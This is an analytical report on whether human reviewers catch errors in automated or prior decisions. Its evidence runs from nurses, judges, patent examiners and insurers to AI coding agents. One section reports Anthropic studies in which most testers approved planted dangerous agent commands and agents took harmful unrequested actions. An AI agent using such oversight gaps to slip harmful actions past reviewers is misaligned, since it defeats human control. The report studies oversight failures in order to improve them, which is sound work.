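Nurses check a medicine side by side, so they can hardly avoid talking about it. Compliance, risk and legal reviewers usually work at separate desks and at different times, which should make it easier to keep their checks independent. However, a case that arrives with a summary, a reason code and two earlier approvals primes the next reviewer just as hearing the drug name primes a second nurse. The Sydney hospital had a detailed written policy on independent checking, but nurses checked only 1% of doses independently, so a policy alone is unlikely to be enough. Hiding earlier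 verdicts made second checkers more effective in the laboratory, and organisations whose reviewers work on screen can do the same.

### Whether any hospital study shows a benefit

A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals and rated only three as good quality. Two of the three tested whether double checks were associated with fewer errors. In one, observers recorded 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, and the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses had checked. In the other, a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 33% of nurse pairs who had to double-check noticed a planted dose error, compared with 9% of those who didn't have to.

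The simulation's difference was not statistically significant, so Koyama and colleagues counted it as showing no association. But the simulation included only 43 pairs, so it is weak evidence against a benefit. The two groups also handled different drugs, insulin and midazolam, and nurses may be warier of insulin regardless of the rules. Even with a double check, two thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose.

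An older trial from the same review shows how much error rates depend on the counting method. Across 129,234 doses on wards for elderly patients, it found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 3.0 with single checks. The observers in Sydney found about 600 per 1,000, at least 200 times as many. Sick children need more complicated doses than elderly patients taking tablets, and the studies defined errors differently, but the older trial also relied on charts and staff incident reports to find errors. A lender that learns about wrong refusals only from complaints may likewise believe that its review chain misses very few of them.

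The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, responded to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended independent checks when hospitals use them selectively. This position is hard to refute with data from wards where independent checks are rare, and Westbrook and colleagues say they couldn't test whether independence helps.

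A randomised simulation from 2026 compared single checks with independent double checks. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave medicines that contained planted errors. Sometimes one nurse checked alone, and sometimes both checked independently. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and independent double checks caught 78%.

If two nurses each catch 66% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch about 89%. The pairs achieved about half of that possible gain, much like the pairs who checked software in the simulated control room. Some of the shortfall probably arose because certain errors were hard for anyone to catch.

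The average hides a large difference between nurses:

| | Single check | Independent double check | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

Experienced nurses got nearly all the possible benefit of a second check, while less experienced nurses got none. The less experienced nurses also found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Earlier laboratory experiments on serial checks had shown that second checkers check less carefully. This result suggests that first checkers can do the same when they know someone will check after them, which matters for whichever department opens the case first.

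In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) uses this trial to argue that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe individual nurses, because the pairs together found more errors than single checkers did. Her argument about time and feasibility is better. An independent check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and nurses told the researchers that it wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

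In interviews covered by the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, some nurses also said they deliberately skipped verifying the patient's identity because they found it impractical, and others said they simply asked the patient or a parent. Asking a parent may be a good check, but it isn't the one in the policy. The review also suggests that nurses may comply more when the hospital pharmacy prepares injections in advance, because the check then takes less time.

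Westbrook also cites a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues, which looked at an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. The study covered 40 months and 4,417 children, and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. Other changes on the unit during those months could have offset a loss of safety. Second checks are also partly meant to prevent very rare disasters, which might not appear among 4,417 patients.

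### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examiners decide alone, but their working conditions resemble those of a reviewer with a long queue. An examiner at the US patent office spends an average of about 19 hours on an application, searching for earlier inventions and deciding whether the new one deserves a patent. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and the examiner must find and write down a reason to refuse it. An examiner who runs out of time is therefore likely to grant the patent.

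Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested whether having less time leads patent examiners to grant invalid patents. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top pay grade get about half as long as those at the bottom. In data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at the senior grade GS-14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at the junior grade GS-7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019).

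Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners through successive promotions. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would have been misleading, because those who reach senior grades may always have been more generous. As promotions reduced the time examiners had for each application, they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which makes it less likely that examiners had merely become better at recognising good applications.

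The design can't completely isolate the effect of time. A promotion also brings status and may bring less supervision, and either could make an examiner more willing to grant. Experience is less of a problem because it grows gradually, while the time allowance drops at the promotion.

When sign-off reviewers are short of time, their decisions shift towards whichever outcome needs no justification. On many approval screens that outcome is approval, because only a rejection needs a written reason. The size of the effect among patent examiners doesn't carry over to legal reviewers, who may have only minutes for a case rather than hours. The rule for promotions may well have a counterpart in legal review, though, if managers expect senior reviewers to clear cases faster.

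### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police usually need a warrant from a judge before they search a home or a phone. An officer submits a sworn written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning sufficient grounds for the search. Much like a legal reviewer of an automated decision, the judge works from a written file, applies a legal standard and hears from only one side.

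In Utah, officers submit warrant affidavits electronically, and the system records, to the second, when a judge opens each one and when they decide. de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed about 33,500 applications to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

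| | Median time | Fastest tenth took no longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2 min 50 s | 57 s |
| Denied | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s |
| All, including withdrawn | 3 min 3 s | 57 s |

The system counts all the time between opening and deciding, including interruptions and any editing of the warrant, so judges spent less time reading than these figures suggest. Requests for blood tests from suspected drunk drivers are short and repetitive, but leaving them out raises the median time for approvals only to 3 minutes 11 seconds. The length of the affidavit had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on an approved application (0.07, where 1 is perfect), although it did have some effect once de Figueiredo and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

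The median time alone does not show that judges skip reading the affidavits. The median approved affidavit has 979 words, so reading it in 2 minutes 50 seconds would require a speed of about 350 words a minute. The average adult reads about 240, but a judge who knows the standard paragraphs could plausibly read faster.

The fastest approvals are harder to explain. Among warrants that judges approved within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, the median affidavit had 1,008 words, of which 438 described the facts. The median review took 43 seconds. Reading only the facts in that time would still require a speed of about 610 words a minute, which is closer to scanning for a keyword than to reading. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, supported by nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

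Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant for a phone. The officer had filled in the form wrongly, and the warrant named no person or address. It authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who read the short warrant should have noticed it.

Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve it. In principle, a denial could be faster, because one missing element is enough to deny, while approval requires all of them. De Figueiredo and colleagues interpret this as judges expecting to approve and finishing quickly if everything looks normal, which is approving by default. But the screen also contributes to the time difference, because a judge has to give a reason to deny an application but gets a mostly completed warrant to sign after approving one.

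### Whether good applications deserve fast approval

Some judges, lawyers and police officers who saw the results thought the system was working as it should. Officers know what judges require and have little reason to waste time on hopeless applications. Experienced judges can find the important facts quickly. If nearly all applications are good, judges are right to approve nearly all of them.

The approval rate doesn't show how many deficient applications judges catch. Judges denied about 6% of first submissions, which would happen if 8% of applications were deficient and judges caught three quarters of them, or if 30% were deficient and judges caught a fifth. De Figueiredo and colleagues have no measure of how many applications deserved approval, and the state doesn't keep the text of denied ones. They read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with thin grounds or an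 overly broad scope. They had expected most to be justified and didn't claim otherwise afterwards.

Differences between judges are more informative. Some approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Judges take turns on call, so colleagues in one district should see broadly similar applications over time. If so, the strict judges rejected many sound applications, the lenient ones approved many weak ones, or both. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty, which may explain part of the gap.

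A company could make a similar comparison at little cost. If one legal reviewer rejects 5% of cases and another rejects none from the same queue, the quality of the software can't explain the difference. The company still wouldn't know which reviewer is right, but it would know where to start re-examining cases.

In some Utah districts, a prosecutor often reads the affidavit before the judge does, which makes a short review chain. In the analysis of all applications, judges spent nearly two minutes more on those a prosecutor had read, though they should have spent less if they relied on the prosecutor. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that prosecutors mostly get involved in complicated cases, which take longer anyway. When they looked only at approved warrants, judges spent less time on those a prosecutor had read. So we can't tell from these data whether judges defer to prosecutors.

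The warrant study also can't show what would happen if the same judges had fewer cases. On that question, de Figueiredo and colleagues cite better evidence from Huang's 2011 study of federal appeals courts. A change in deportation policy after the September 2001 attacks had sent some of these courts a surge of immigration cases. Huang's results suggest that the overloaded courts then began to find fewer faults in trial courts' rulings on ordinary civil cases.

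The civil cases were unrelated to the surge, so a sudden improvement in trial judges' rulings is an unlikely explanation. Appeals judges are about as expert and independent as reviewers can be, and they normally decide in panels. If a rising caseload makes them more deferential, it probably has the same effect on compliance and legal departments. A lender could therefore weaken its review of credit refusals by giving the same reviewers an unrelated queue of fraud alerts.

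### When proposers adjust to the approver

Bank lending comes closer to a commercial review chain. In many banks, a loan officer who knows the customer proposes a credit rating, and a credit officer in another department has to approve it. Banks require this approval partly because the loan officer may want to please the customer or win the business.

Brown, Schaller, Westerfeld and Heusler studied credit ratings for small businesses at Swiss banks. They found that loan officers proposed inflated ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. Credit officers expected this and lowered many ratings, but reversed only part of the inflation. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers were least likely to correct.

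Suppose a loan officer thinks a business deserves a 5 on a scale where higher is better, but expects the credit officer to take off one point. He proposes a 6, and the credit officer lowers it to 5. The log records a correction, but the customer gets the same rating as if the loan officer had been honest and nobody had reviewed it. If the credit officer is busy and approves the 6, the result is worse than an honest rating with no review. A high override rate may therefore show only that proposers inflate their ratings because they expect reviewers to lower them.

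Utah's police officers adjusted to their reviewers too, by waiting for a lenient judge or resubmitting warrants. One officer submitted a warrant seventeen times. Resubmission can be good if the officer adds the missing facts, but bad if he only rewords the affidavit until it passes.

The people who work with a scoring model may try to get its refusals past compliance, although the model itself has no stake in the outcome and won't inflate a score to do so. A business unit that knows which fields compliance checks can make sure those fields are complete, and a development team can learn which explanations the legal department accepts. This is easier when reviewers always check the same items, so checking a few unpredictable ones would make it harder, although the bank study didn't test that remedy.

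### When refusal is the easy option

Tired reviewers may refuse by default rather than approve. Baer and Schnall (2021) examined 26,501 decisions by credit officers at a large bank on borrowers' requests to change their repayment terms. Officers approved fewer requests around midday than early or late in the working day. Baer and Schnall interpret this as decision fatigue, the growing tendency to choose the easiest option after making many decisions. Refusing was easier for these officers because approving meant judging whether the borrower could keep to the new terms.

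One study estimated that a bank would have collected about $500,000 more in one month if its officers had approved requests at the early-morning rate all day. Most studies of sign-off can't estimate how much money needless rejections lose.

The evidence for fatigue itself is indirect. The researchers didn't randomly assign requests to times of day, so the midday requests may have been weaker or more complicated. Approvals also recovered later in the day, which wouldn't happen if officers only became more tired with each case, although a lunch break could explain the recovery.

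The credit officers and the patent examiners both drifted towards the option that took less work, which was refusing for the officers and granting for the examiners. An organisation therefore has to look at its own screens and rules to predict which way its reviewers will err. In the loan example, the software recommends refusing the applicant and the reviewer can finish the case by approving that recommendation, so a tired reviewer will tend to let wrong refusals through. The opposite could happen if one button returned a case to the business for "more information" and the reviewer's target counted it as completed. A tired reviewer could then clear her queue by sending back sound decisions.

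### Compliance, risk and legal reviewers in sequence

No published study appears to have measured how many wrong decisions compliance, risk and legal reviewers catch when they review the same cases in turn. There also seems to be no study that compares such a chain with a single reviewer, or that estimates how much a compliance approval changes what legal does next. A vendor or consultant who quotes a catch rate for such a chain would have to explain where it came from.

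The field studies lack the distinguishing features of serial sign-off on automated decisions. Two nurses checking a dose don't have separate remits, and a credit officer corrects a colleague he may know well rather than software. None of the studies follows a case through three departments, so it is still unknown whether a third approver adds anything in practice.

Confidentiality probably explains part of the gap, since few companies would want to publish how often their legal department missed an unlawful decision. Studying reviewers also takes more work when errors are rare. In the Sydney hospital, about 40% of doses had at least one error, so observers who watched 5,000 doses had plenty of errors to study. If only 1% of a lender's automated decisions are wrong, researchers would have to re-examine 10,000 of them to find about 100 errors. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours,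 or about a year for three people. They would also need access to records that the original reviewers may never have seen.

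## Records of human approval of automated decisions

Insurers, police forces and software companies already ask people to approve what software recommends, and some of their approval figures are public. Most of these figures show that reviewers almost never disagree with the software. A low override rate alone can't prove rubber-stamping, though critics often treat it as proof.

### How much an override rate can prove

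If software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its decisions, and a reviewer who approves everything overrides none. In a batch of 200 decisions, the perfect reviewer would override about two on average. But in roughly one in seven such batches, the software would make no mistakes, and the two reviewers' records would look identical.

The override rate also mixes correct objections with mistaken ones. Let E be the share of decisions that are wrong, C the catch rate, and F the share of sound decisions that reviewers reject. The override rate is then

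O = C × E + F × (1 − E)

Reviewers must override a decision to catch an error, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If they override 1% of decisions and 10% of decisions are wrong, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override is correct. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, the same override rate is consistent with any catch rate from zero to 100%. A low override rate therefore indicates that reviewers miss most errors only if there is separate evidence that errors are much more common than overrides.

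A reviewer who spends less time on a case than it takes to read the file can't have checked it properly. But spending enough time doesn't guarantee a good check, since the students who followed the robot in the circuit-board experiment took the usual time and still missed defects.

A later audit of outcomes gives the error rate if auditors re-examine a random sample that includes approved cases. Appeals and complaints are a poor substitute because many people never contest a wrong decision.

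The most direct evidence of whether reviewers look for errors is how they respond to known ones. An organisation can plant errors, or trace who approved an error that was discovered later. It can also check whether overrides rise after the software gets worse. If the error rate doubles and reviewers override decisions no more often, they probably weren't looking for errors.

### Cigna's refusals in 1.2 seconds

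The American health insurer Cigna has refused claims through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for refusal and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published internal figures for the doctors' part of this process. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and took an average of 1.2 seconds over each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former Cigna doctors said they signed refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

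The override rate is unknown because the figures count only refusals, not flagged claims that a doctor decided to pay. Even without that rate, a doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the signature added no medical judgement to the software's result, whether or not that result was right.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay claims for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and don't stop anyone from receiving care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

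Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, defended it on grounds of cost. Refusing a claim normally could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had saved money by paying small claims without looking at them. PxDx let it refuse those claims cheaply, also without looking at them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million.

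Muney and other former executives also said that patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. For 300,000 refusals, that would mean 15,000 appeals and 285,000 refusals that nobody looked at again. Even if Cigna published the result of every appeal, the error rate among the other refusals would remain unknown, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases or more patience than those who don't.

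According to a former executive, Cigna's legal department had approved the idea of PxDx, although some executives thought it might fall into a legal grey zone. This approval covered the system rather than individual refusals.

### Where the Cigna lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna 2025.05.23 JOINT SCHEDULING REPORT* (2025), they say that Cigna's doctors used an algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

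On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. The surviving claims concern unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the interests of plan members), according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the patients amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that he also agreed that three patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

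*Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026) shows that the two sides were still exchanging evidence on 24 August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' signatures amounted to the review that Cigna had promised its members. If the evidence becomes public, it could include missing information such as how often doctors declined to sign.

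### Government scores that officials seldom change

Until 2019, Poland's employment service automatically sorted job seekers into three categories but left the final choice to its advisors. Advisors overrode the category in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. If 5% of the categories were wrong, advisors corrected at most 12% of the errors.

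But nobody seems to have established what share of the categories were wrong. That would be hard, because the category was partly a judgement about how much help a person needed, and two careful advisors could disagree about it. The override count may also understate how often advisors disagreed with the result. Advisors interviewed the job seekers and entered their answers, so an advisor who disliked a result could have changed an answer instead of overriding the category.

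Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so an advisor might have examined a case, noticed a mistake and left it uncorrected. Even if the 0.58% figure were reliable, it would therefore not show that advisors approved by default.

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. In 2022, the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that police officers kept the software's score in 95% of cases. Officers could raise a score but not lower it, so in the remaining 5% the officer presumably thought the woman was in more danger than her score indicated. Whether 5% is too few depends on how often VioGén underestimates the danger.

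The New York Times reported in July 2024 that in 55 of 98 killings covered by a judicial review, the woman's score had been negligible or low. This is alarming, but it doesn't give a catch rate. If most women get low scores, some of the killings will be in that group even if the scores are reasonable. A high score also brings police protection, which may prevent the attack that would have shown the score to be right. To judge the officers, an auditor would have to reread the files as they stood on the day of the decision and ask which scores a careful officer would have raised.

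In 2021, the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that officials disagreed with only 3.2% of the assessments made by RisCanvi, the Catalan system for prisoners. If officials accept a score that is too low and release the prisoner, a new crime may reveal the mistake, but if they accept one that is too high, the prisoner may stay inside and never get the chance to prove it wrong. Similarly, the lender in the loan example never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

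The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends what officials should do next in a case. In November 2024, the Guardian described training material that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to explain why, but they could accept one with a click and no explanation. The Home Office said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation individually.

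Without an override rate, time per case or audit of outcomes, nobody outside the department can tell how carefully officials check. The screen also makes any future override rate harder to interpret, because it requires a written reason only for rejections. Like the patent examiners, a busy official may lean towards the option that needs no written reason, even after a good check. The reasons on file will explain only the rejections, but an auditor looking for missed errors needs to know why officials accepted the rest.

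### Permission prompts for AI agents

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its standard mode, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it counted, so the difference may not reflect a change in behaviour.

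Anthropic interprets users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many click reflexively. That rate alone doesn't support this conclusion. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, users who reject 3% of prompts could be stopping every dangerous one, along with many harmless commands they didn't want.

For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude sometimes presents before a larger task. This suggests that users are willing to say no when a decision interests them. But rejecting a plan often means preferring another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Users who have read a plan carefully also have some reason to approve the steps that follow, though perhaps less than they think. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

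A test with known errors provides much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them use the agent in a practice environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it isn't conclusive because Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

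The testers also weren't reviewing their own code, and a developer whose own files are at risk might look harder. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, so reviewers could do much better and still be unreliable.

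Anthropic also audited the outcomes of real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. These rates cover only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

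### What experienced users do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These figures measure how often users switch the approval prompts off, but don't show how carefully they read the prompts that remain.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

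That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of checking. An agent that runs without prompts probably does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since people who distrusted it had less reason to keep using it.

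None of this shows how many harmful actions either group stopped. To measure this, Anthropic would need to plant the same errors in the sessions of new and experienced users, including those who watch without approving actions.

The 290 public reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* have the opposite limitation, because they cover only cases where something went wrong. They date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from public bug trackers. In 80 of the 105 reports where user review contributed to the damage, the user had let the agent act without asking, so at most 25 involved only prompts that the user had answered. The reports are mainly evidence of missing review, and weaker evidence of how people perform when they do review.

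Users would rarely report a dangerous command they had blocked, so the reports can't be used to calculate how often users catch such commands. They also can't cover damage that nobody noticed. Among the reports where the user's awareness was clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but that share would probably be lower if silent damage were as easy to find.

### Code review when output doubles

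Software teams usually have a colleague review a proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

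Output per active developer roughly doubled. Total changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
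| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. If the shares in the table apply to the same periods, the number with a human comment rose more slowly than the total, from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

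A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and He and colleagues have no measure of how long reviewers spent reading. Changes with the company's AI label took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, but that includes time when the change was waiting. Their figures therefore show less recorded evidence of review without proving that people read less carefully.

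He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of changes that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. That share is an unreliable measure of how often reviewers override automated decisions. Its rise would suggest more scrutiny, but the share of changes with a human comment almost halved over the same period, and developers abandon changes for many reasons.

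The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-labelled change. This is some evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or human review may never have prevented many of the errors that lead teams to undo changes.

The damage may also take longer to appear. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and the company may have put its AI label on safer changes. To learn what the lost human review was worth, the company could have experienced engineers closely examine a random sample of changes that nobody had commented on.

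*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in comments in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on changes that used AI, and to 46% on changes with no trace of it. Because comments also fell in the second group, the decline is hard to attribute to distrust or overtrust of AI output alone. Overloaded reviewers may be commenting less on everything, though some of the changes with no trace of AI may still have used it.

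### Records with more than one check

Most of these records cover decisions with a single approver. Polish advisors and Claude Code users decide alone, so their figures can't show what happens when a second person knows that a first has approved.

One Cigna patient's appeal comes closer to a chain. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, claimed $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. One Cigna doctor refused the claim, and when van Terheyden appealed, a second upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. That reason suggests the second doctor had looked at the records. An outside doctor then reviewed them and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A single appeal can't show how often it takes an outside reviewer to reverse a refusal.

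Anthropic's test allows a rough calculation for two checks, because the automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands that only one of them blocked, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
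| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers after the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software allowed, but they caught 6. The testers decided without the software's verdict, so deference can't explain the shared misses. More likely, the commands the software missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

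A person who knew that an automated check had already passed a command might do even worse. He et al.'s company could investigate this because at least 52% of its changes had both an AI review and a human one by the end of the study (the shares with each type, 84% and 68%, add up to 152%). If reviewers comment less on similar changes after the AI review finds nothing, they may be relying on it. He et al. don't report that comparison.

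### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everybody follows them. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that research suggests they mostly can't do, such as spotting a system's mistakes and knowing when to overrule it. An agency can still satisfy the rule by appointing a reviewer. The reviewer's presence makes a flawed or controversial system look acceptable, and when the system fails, the blame can fall on the reviewer instead of the people who chose it.

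Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies, but he doesn't propose removing people from decisions. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public would be able to review and approve the justification and evidence.

The best reply is that many of these records show what happens when organisations prevent oversight, which is a reason to enforce the rules properly. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim and an advisor whose manager forbids overrides had no fair chance to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that current oversight of AI agents fails but should be redesigned, for example by making users pause at important points and rotating reviewers before their attention fades.

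A requirement for human review also gives people something to enforce. Courthouse News reported that Judge Drozd let patients' legal claims against Cigna go ahead because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. If Cigna had promised only that software would compare two codes, the software would have refused the same insurance claims, but the patients would have had a weaker case.

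This reply is convincing about Cigna but less so about Anthropic's testers. No manager forbade them to object, and the dangerous command was on the screen, yet more than 86% approved it. Enforcement is also slow. More than three years after the patients sued, the court hasn't decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right, and it would also apply to a company that relies on three approvers. But approval in advance can't replace checks on individual cases.

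## Case reports of chains in which every reviewer signed

A log can show that reviewers approved nearly everything, but it rarely shows what they knew or believed at the time. Courts and official inquiries can often find out, because they can question witnesses under oath and read their emails.

The case reports describe several ways a whole chain can approve a mistake. The reviewers may all believe the same wrong thing, lack the information that would expose the error, or have too many cases to read. Or someone may object, but the objection gets no further.

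### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it intended to pass on about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent the lenders nearly $894 million of its own money, which paid off the loan three years early.

Judge Jesse Furman reconstructed the mistake in his trial opinion of February 2021. The Second Circuit's appeal decision, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), repeats his account almost word for word.

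The transaction was unusual because some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest due up to that day. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to change the settings to divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to a "wash account" inside the bank. Otherwise, Flexcube would send the principal to the lenders as well.

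Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the payment. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

| Person | What he had to go on | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Three fields that controlled where the principal went | Entered the wash account in one field only |
| Checker | The maker's settings | Accepted them and emailed the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account |
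| Approver | The checker's email | Replied that it looked good |

According to Citibank's manual, the wash account had to be entered in all three fields, but the maker, the checker and the approver all believed that one was enough.

Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, and the staff chose to continue. The warning didn't state the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, a correct payment would have triggered the same warning.

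The three men shared a false belief about how one setting worked, so blind checks would not have helped. They had about an hour between the instruction to proceed and the transfers, and none of them seems to have had any doubts. They also lacked some information, and a warning that gave the total would probably have stopped them.

The checker had missed the error when he reviewed the settings, but he found it the next day when he saw where the money had gone during a routine review of the previous day's transactions. At first the team still believed their settings were right and thought Flexcube had malfunctioned.

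Furman remarked that the six-eye procedure had generally worked. That is plausible for payments, because a bank usually notices when a large sum is missing. A wrong credit refusal leaves no money missing, so a lender can't infer from a lack of known errors that its own chain works.

Furman ruled that the lenders could keep about $500 million that they had refused to return. The appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment, but the reversal didn't change the account of how the three approvals failed.

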